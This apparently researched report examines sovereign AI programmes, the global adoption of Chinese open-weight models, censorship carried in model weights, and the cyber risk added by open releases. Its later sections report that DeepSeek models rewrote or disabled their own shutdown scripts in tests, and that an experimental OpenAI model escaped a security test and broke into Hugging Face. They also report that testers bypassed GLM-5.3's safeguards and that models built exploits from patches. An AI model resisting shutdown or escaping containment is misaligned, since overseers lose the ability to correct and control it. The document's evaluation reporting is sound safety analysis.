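How much spending the order caused is less clear. The European Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on June 3, nine days before the order, with a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade but no confirmed financing. Governments had also started 51 sovereign AI projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, so the push was already well under way. South Korea announced a $919 billion data-centre plan in July, but Kan and colleagues expect Korea to sell much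 of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. The order gave supporters of sovereign AI their best argument, but how far it changed policy will become clear in later budgets.

### How much independence the money buys

A ministry can already protect itself against what happened in June by keeping a downloaded copy of a foreign model such as Llama or Qwen, which costs a tiny fraction of what training a national model would.

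Training its own model protects a country if foreign developers gradually stop releasing open models or restrict their use. Kan and colleagues imagine a user in 2028 who must keep everything on its own machines and is stuck with a model from 2027 because developers have stopped publishing new ones. They also see licences getting stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from hosting models to negotiate a separate agreement, whereas K2's largest users only had to credit the model. A country with an experienced team and enough chips could keep developing models without Moonshot, though it would probably be some way behind.

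Most programmes build on an existing open model. Of the 25 model projects in CNAS's index that disclose which model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen is the base for projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Countries that build on these models can run and alter them freely, but they depend on Meta or Alibaba for the next big improvement.

Korea's rule that teams train every component removes that dependence but not the country's dependence on foreign chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. Kan and colleagues observe that Korea can finance land, power and buildings but cannot make chips that compete with Nvidia's. A ban on chip exports would take longer to cause harm than the June order did, because chips already installed would keep working, but it would prevent the country from training larger models later.

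Sovereignty also depends on who operates the chips. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a system that the American company Oracle runs. The data stays in the emirate, but Oracle has to obey American law.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls what governments and companies are buying "strategic diversification". That is a more realistic aim than independence. A government with Llama, Qwen and a modest national model on its own servers still depends on foreign suppliers, but no single foreign government can leave it without an AI model.

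### Do these models need to be at the frontier?

According to CNAS, all sovereign models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Motif beat American open models, but those are weaker than the best closed models, so its success doesn't contradict CNAS's finding.

Supporters reply that a public model can be valuable without being the best. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. If American models are only a few percentage points better, she doubts that catching up would be worth the cost.

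Ticino's translator is good evidence that a weaker model can be enough for a well-defined task, but it is less convincing as a case for training a national model from scratch, since the canton might have got similar results by fine-tuning Llama or Qwen. Apertus has the biggest advantage over those models when users need to know what it was trained on, for example to check that its developers respected copyright or to study how it learned a rare language.

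Some developers are unwilling to settle for less capable models. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, argues that small models alone cannot close the gap with the global technology companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). The gap matters more to LG than to Ticino because LG wants to sell an expert model that competes with those companies' models. Competing would be expensive. Shamir notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic.

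The supporters' reply is hardest to defend in cybersecurity. A translation model remains useful when a better one appears, but a defender whose model misses a flaw is vulnerable if an attacker's newer model finds it. Shamir therefore thinks defence requires access to frontier models, and he wants Europe to negotiate for that access while also developing its own models. The EU had just tried negotiating. In early June it agreed a deal to give its cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5, but the American order shut the model down within days.

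## Who uses the models, and does use bring influence?

People download Chinese open models more than American ones, and far more than any sovereign model that another government has paid for. But the public still mostly uses American chatbots, which received 93% of visits to the leading chatbots' websites in August 2025. That figure leaves out phone apps and models that companies run themselves, and the other measures of use are also incomplete.

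### Downloads

Hugging Face counts downloads of each model it hosts. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used these counts to compare countries and found Chinese developers slightly ahead. The Decoder published a table showing a much larger Chinese lead, and Lambert and Brand (2026) found an even larger one in *The ATOM Report*.

| Count | What it covers | Chinese share | American share |
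|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of models less than a year old, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | All kinds of models less than a year old, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The shares differ mainly because the counts credit downloads differently. In the first count, online communities and unaffiliated users account for more than half of all downloads. Many of them repackage a company's model, for example by compressing it to fit on a laptop, and the count credits them instead of the company. Unaffiliated users have 33.8% of downloads in the first count but 13.9% in the second, probably because the second credits the original developer. Lambert and Brand compare only established developers from China, the United States and Europe.

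Download counts are also a poor guide to how much a model is used. A bank that downloads Qwen once and runs it for 10,000 employees counts once, while an automated software test that downloads the same model every hour counts many times. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day and excluding older models, which outdated software keeps downloading even when nobody needs them.

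Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all past downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. Qwen, which comes in many small versions, accounts for about four-fifths of downloads of Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's count. China's lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence of how much people use its most capable models.

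In August 2026 Alibaba gave an even higher figure of more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which would come to a little over 900 million in six months. Downloads may have grown since then, and Alibaba may have included other websites and other kinds of models. Fortune compares the 3 billion with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those are Hugging Face's figures for 2026, so the real gap could be smaller.

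### Derivatives

Publishing an altered version of a model, known as a derivative, shows more commitment than downloading it. Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, more than those of Google's and Meta's models combined. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 by August, with around 200 new ones a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) puts the number above 170,000 at the start of December. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

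Many derivatives are the same model in a compressed or converted form. After excluding common conversions and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, Lambert and Brand still found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Europe's share had fallen from a peak of 58% to 4%.

Few derivatives are widely used. About 86% of all models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The large American derivatives are better evidence that Chinese models have become a standard starting point. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, while others were only compressed or adapted to particular chips.

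### Requests through OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models and publishes how many tokens each one processes. In the week to November 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, 29 times as many as a year earlier. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Chinese models therefore handled at least 53% of the total.

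These figures leave out the developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. If a company buys access to Claude or ChatGPT directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, its requests to those models don't appear on OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they thought it favoured models that are hard to get elsewhere.

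American models clearly led in the same week when ranked by spending rather than tokens, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending on coding, one of the largest categories, compared with 10% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 5% for the DeepSeek model that processed nearly a third of all tokens on OpenRouter.

Prices explain much of the difference. 凤凰网 lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50. A customer could buy ten tokens from GLM for every one from Claude and still spend more on Claude. Developers also tend to give cheap models high-volume, routine work, so a large share of tokens doesn't mean an equally large share of important tasks.

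### Two figures that lost their context

*State of AI*, OpenRouter's 2025 study by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, found that Chinese open models reached nearly 30% of tokens in some weeks and averaged about 13% over the year. Both figures cover only usage on OpenRouter, but headlines typically presented the higher one as a worldwide share, as in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

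The other figure, that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models, misstates a 2025 remark by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that worked with OpenRouter on the study. Casado was describing start-ups that build on open models, which he put at 20–30% of the total. 80% of that group is 16–24% of start-ups, and all the companies he was describing had sought funding from one investor.

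Chinese models' share of use has grown a lot since then, so both figures are out of date as well as misquoted. On OpenRouter, it is now far above 30%.

### American companies

American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. From early February 2026 the share was above 30% every week, according to Quartz (2026), and by mid-July it had reached a record 58%, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) names DoorDash and Airbnb among the companies that have adopted Chinese models.

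Data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, suggest that the shift is much smaller across American business. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spend money on AI paid for a platform that serves open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. This share includes customers using American open models. It probably excludes companies that run a downloaded model themselves or rent one from their usual cloud provider, so the true share could be well above 6%. But OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate what American companies buy.

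Demand for Chinese and open models depends heavily on how long American prices stay low. One business customer in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* said that Anthropic and OpenAI sell tokens at a huge discount through monthly subscriptions. The customer expected to look seriously at Chinese and open models once the discounts end. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks American developers will respond by keeping their prices down or publishing good open models of their own.

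### Developing countries

Cheung and Wang write that Chinese open models are spreading quickly in Africa and Latin America. Egypt, Thailand and Uganda have sovereign models built on China's Qwen. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

DeepSeek's free app probably explains much of this. Its users depend on a Chinese company's servers, just as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI's, while a ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't depend on outside servers. Figures for "Chinese AI in Africa" usually combine the two kinds of use, although their political consequences are very different. China is also offering access to models through a new international organisation, so the number of dependent users could grow.

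### Armed forces

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small amount for a language model. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it to help with gathering intelligence and making operational decisions. Meta replied that its licence prohibited this use and that the version was outdated. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

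Chinese military buyers have since turned to domestic models. In October 2025 Reuters found references to DeepSeek in a dozen of that year's procurement notices from Chinese military bodies, and to Qwen in one. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support missions on its own at up to 50 kilometres an hour. The notices and the presentation are good evidence of interest, but they don't show how well the systems work or whether soldiers use them.

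Armed forces value open weights because they can run the model on machines with no outside connection. Cheung and Wang point out that a military can then test and fine-tune the model on classified data. A closed model from a Chinese company would keep the data in China, but the company could still withdraw the service. Any other country's armed forces can also run Chinese open models offline.

### Does a model carry its country's rules?

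Many people in Washington and Beijing expect adoption to bring influence. Luong sees this as a threat to American control of technical standards. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, welcomes it and argues that countries that receive open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it." He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it works better than exporting the rules alone.

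Use of a country's models plausibly spreads its technical methods. Engineers who work with DeepSeek's models learn its techniques, and SK Telecom used one of those techniques in a model it trained entirely by itself. When most new derivative models start from Qwen, programmers also have a reason to make their tools work well with Qwen first.

But many of the standards around Chinese models are American. DeepSeek's hosted service accepts requests in a format OpenAI introduced, so customers can switch to it easily. R1's licence comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and most people download the model from Hugging Face. Chinese developers adopted these standards to attract foreign users, and so far this need has influenced the developers at least as much as their models have influenced users.

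Zhang's argument is harder to support for governance norms. A government can run Qwen without adopting China's rules on speech, data or company registration, because the licence doesn't require it to. Cheung and Wang cite no country that changed its laws after adopting a Chinese model. Even if one did, it would be hard to tell whether the model was the cause, because governments already close to Beijing are more likely to choose both Chinese technology and Chinese rules.

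### Censorship inside the weights

Chinese rules do reach foreign users in one way, through censorship trained into the models. Chinese law requires public chatbots to avoid politically forbidden content, and developers meet this requirement partly through training, so some of the censorship remains in the weights that users download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a government that competes with China, but outside researchers have found similar behaviour.

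*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiments on derivatives. It introduces a method for getting a model to list the topics it refuses to discuss. One of the models tested was DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight version of R1, built on Meta's Llama. On sensitive Chinese topics, it often skipped its usual reasoning and gave what looked like memorised, party-approved answers. Distillation apparently passed the censorship on to a model with an American base.

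The same researchers tested R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American search company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship and then published. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts, many of them on subjects that Chinese censors restrict. The 70-billion-weight version answered freely, but some of the refusals came back in a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely. Retraining may have changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid part of the work. Users who run compressed models to save memory can't assume that earlier corrections still work.

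Political training may also affect unrelated work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs and added irrelevant details to the requests. R1's code normally had serious security flaws 19% of the time, but the rate rose to 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules. That seems more likely than deliberate sabotage, which would be more useful if it didn't depend on the request mentioning Tibet.

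All these experiments measured what models produce. They didn't measure whether readers came to agree with Beijing, which would be much better evidence of influence. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices will rarely encounter the censorship. The risk is greater for a school, a news service or a government translating public information, especially if its staff test the model only on ordinary questions. American models have political biases too, but a user can compare several of them, and no American law requires their developers to leave out particular historical events.

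### Demand for chips and clouds

Free Chinese models could also lead foreign users to buy Chinese hardware, but at present they often help sell American hardware. Hugging Face notes that most open models work best on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and AMD, the second-largest American maker of AI chips, each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Many were existing models, including Chinese ones, that they had adapted to their own chips.

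Foreign users of Qwen don't need Alibaba's cloud either. China would gain much more influence if it sold a country a package of Huawei chips, a data centre, maintenance and an installed model. The buyer would then need Huawei for spare parts and repairs. That influence would come mainly from the hardware, and China could get it with a closed model too.

### How easily users can leave

Beijing could not switch off copies of Qwen that a country had already downloaded. The country could also retrain them, though the Perplexity case shows that the retrained models would need careful testing.

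Users can also replace an open model quickly. Hugging Face estimates that active interest in a new one lasts about six weeks on average. Meta's long lead gave it little lasting power over developers who use OpenRouter. Its share of the tokens going to open models there peaked at 37% in January 2025, and a year later none of its models was among the ten most used open models.

Some users are slower to switch models. Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, long after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model, tested it and had it approved would have to repeat much of that work to switch. But it could keep its training data and tests, as Singapore's national team did when it moved from Google's Gemma to Qwen.

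Users still depend on developers for future versions. If Chinese companies were the only ones publishing good large models, users would therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with China. American companies still publish some. Lambert and Brand compared models' downloads with the number expected for their size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of it. Many users of large open models seem willing to choose an American one when a good one is available.

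## How much danger does an open release add?

Most people who download an open model use it for ordinary work such as writing code or answering customers' questions. A release adds danger only if it lets somebody do harm that would otherwise have been harder or more expensive. Researchers call this marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't.

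The danger an open release adds depends on what the model can do, what existing tools allow, who can afford to run the model, and how fast defenders adapt. A model that writes fraudulent emails adds very little, since many other models can do the same. A model that can break into a company's network without human help adds more, at least until the company fixes the weaknesses the model exploits.

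Comparing each release only with existing models can hide a large cumulative increase in danger. If each of ten successive releases raises the expected damage by 5%, each looks harmless next to the one before, but together they raise the damage by 63%. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models. DeepSeek's new release policy uses both, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

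If another company will publish a similar model next month, holding one back delays access by only a month. Interviewed by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica similarly doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. This is a good argument against one developer holding back alone, but it wouldn't apply if all the leading developers did so.

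### How far behind are open models?

An open release adds the most danger when the model can do something that no earlier open model could. Several groups have therefore measured the capability lag, the time an open model takes to catch up with a closed one. The most fully described measurement is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

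AISI first gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new.

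AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and the research organisation Epoch AI have made their own estimates.

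| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
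| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show clearly whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell, but Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months in October 2025 to four (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The US commerce secretary has also used CAISI's work politically. When CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, he said in a statement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." But CAISI's cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 agrees with the one from Britain's AISI.

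How much a lag in months matters also depends on how fast models are improving. Using 291 cyber tasks, Lyptus Research found that open models were 5.7 months behind the best closed models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It measured tasks by how long they take a human expert, and found that the length models can handle had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were therefore one doubling behind, able to manage tasks of about an hour and a half when the best closed models could manage about three hours.

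Test results may also overstate how capable open models are. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open models keep up well with closed ones on popular benchmarks but are much less reliable across varied, independent work.

### Did Mythos become downloadable?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The company's head of security testing told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and also write exploits, programs that take advantage of them (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August 7 and November 7.

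| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, about level with a closed model from February |
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but delays its weights by two weeks |
| End of August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| September 29 | Anthropic announces that models like Mythos Preview have arrived |

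Kimi K3 came close on one measure even before the period began. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and K3 also completed it, in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best result for an attacker is to be able to run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes had switched off the American models' hosted safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from those models.

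GLM-5.3 narrowed this gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution in April was justified. But Japan's AI safety institute also found a large improvement. In its tests, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

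At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could complete the multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular uses to test models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete one. GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of 13 at least once but still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

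The forecast was therefore roughly right about building exploits, but it overestimated how reliably open models could carry out long attacks. Epoch AI's figures leave some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October, which gives late March or April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release instead gives January or February, which would mean it had not yet caught up.

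In July, AISI warned that the lag it had reported might not hold for a sudden improvement like Mythos Preview. The warning was reasonable, since AISI ranked that improvement among the largest it had seen since it began testing. In less than five months, however, an open model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

By then the best closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved a harder simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. GPT-6 Astra was available by late October, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between February and May 2027, or a little earlier.

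### What existing tools already allowed

If attackers could already do most of what Anthropic's Mythos Preview did, an open copy of it would add less danger. The company AISLE tried to show that they could by giving smaller models the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. All eight models spotted a serious memory error in FreeBSD, a free operating system, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

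AISLE's test was much easier than Anthropic's because AISLE gave its models a short passage of code that contained a flaw. Finding that passage among millions of lines of code is a large part of the work. The test still shows that a patient person with a small open model and a good way of choosing passages could have found some of the same flaws.

The danger also depends on the software around a model. This software lets the model run programs, read the results and try again, and people can improve it without changing the weights. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests of models alone underestimate the danger for this reason. An open model can become more dangerous after its release, so the developer's tests from that time can go out of date.

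### How well the safeguards hold

Anyone with a model's weights can remove the safeguards built into them. Even when left in place, the safeguards of recent open models have done little to stop testers. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked against Anthropic's own protected models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers.

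CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other open Chinese models. This helps people who use it through Z.ai's service, but it does less to prevent misuse of downloaded copies, because someone who has a copy can alter the model instead of tricking it.

In November 2026 Concordia AI tested the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews reports that in the shutdown test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to switch it off in 40% of runs without the provider's hosted safeguards and in 12% with them. The safeguards, which a downloaded copy lacks, therefore prevented about 70% of the attempts.

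The arrangement gave DeepSeek little power over the result. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company agreed not to review, change or block the findings. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the fee did not depend on them. It also notes Concordia's warning that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, so the 40% does not predict what happens in ordinary use.

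A similar test by another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, helps explain the behaviour. In *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, Blanco (2026) reports that a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, disabled its shutdown script in 39% of runs when told only that a shutdown was coming. When it was instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to between 2% and 2.56%. The model may mostly have been trying to finish its task, as its original instructions didn't give the shutdown priority. Even 2% would be too high for a system that runs thousands of tasks a day.

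Neither result is enough to show how much danger publishing the weights added, because that also depends on what the model could do after avoiding a shutdown. Concordia found that V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026). Releasing V4 Pro therefore probably added little danger beyond that of the models people could already download.

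### Who can afford to run them

Hugging Face's page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists the model for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Even at half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. GLM-5.3 is about a ninth of the size. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion weights, which would need 160 gigabytes at the same precision.

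An attacker can rent the machines cheaply. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far, but an attacker can make many more attempts for the same money. If a model succeeds once in ten tries, as K3 did on The Last Ones, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten tries and 90% in 22.

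Repeated attempts are riskier for an attacker on a real network. AISI's network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a company might notice the first failed attack and block the rest. Cheap attempts are most useful against victims who aren't watching their networks, such as small firms and badly funded hospitals.

States with skilled hackers gain less from an open model because they can already do much of this work and could train or steal a model of their own. Criminal groups that lack experts but can spend a few thousand dollars have more to gain. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper models for this reason.

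### How fast defenders can react

The lag gives defenders time to use a closed model before attackers have an open one of similar ability. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone then had to write a fix for each one, and users had to install it.

Attackers can exploit a security flaw after developers write a fix but before users install it. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users. In a controlled test, Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3. The model worked out what each fix corrected and built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required the victim to click on something.

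Skilled people could do this long before AI, but they were scarce and expensive. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so even a few days' delay leaves many people exposed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can shorten the delay by shipping fixes sooner. A hospital would find it much harder to shorten the delay, because it may have to test every update on medical equipment first.

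### Making the weights themselves safer

A developer could try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. On unrelated subjects, these models did as well as models trained on unfiltered data. They still showed substantial resistance to learning the missing material after the researchers had tried to teach it to them for 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text.

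Other researchers have altered finished models to make later retraining harder. O'Brien and colleagues found that these methods rarely withstood more than a few dozen training steps. Filtering the training data works better because the model never learns the knowledge, whereas later alterations tend to hide it.

Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights and might infer some of the missing material from related science. Developers have to filter before training, so filtering can't fix models that people have already downloaded.

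Filtering training data would be harder to use against hacking. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding a flaw to attack it, and both depend on general programming ability. Removing everything relevant from the data would probably make a model worse at programming, including at finding bugs, an ability Z.ai advertises in GLM-5.3.

In July 2026 AISI concluded that no current approach guaranteed safety, but that combining several could reduce the risk. Two months later, Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) still treated better methods for removing dangerous abilities as something for American researchers to develop. Filtering looks useful enough for developers to adopt in biology now, but nothing comparable is ready for cybersecurity.

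### What defenders gain

Defenders can use open models too, and a closed model's safeguards sometimes block their work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but Hall reports that their safeguards blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead.

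The hosted safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, because both had the same code and asked similar questions. OpenAI and Anthropic partly solve this by giving vetted organisations special access. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get such access.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities medium to high severity. The count comes from the company selling the model, and the benefit depends on how many of the flaws have been fixed.

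Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different victims, since Delangue's company has engineers who could set up an open model during an attack, while most hospitals depend on suppliers.

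Closed models can also help defenders. Mythos Preview found its 10,000 vulnerabilities while access was restricted, which gave its users a head start on attackers that a public release would not have. Open models help defenders who are excluded from restricted access, including small companies, researchers and organisations in countries that the US government or Anthropic doesn't trust.

### Misuse so far

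The best-known attacks carried out mainly by AI involved closed models. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that used its model Claude. An OpenAI model carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. Booz Allen also lists a reported August 2026 campaign by suspected Chinese attackers against government bodies in an Asian country.

Ordinary criminals use AI to write fraudulent messages and copy websites. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws, the kind the latest models are best at finding. He thinks criminals haven't needed them, because so many organisations leave flaws unfixed for years.

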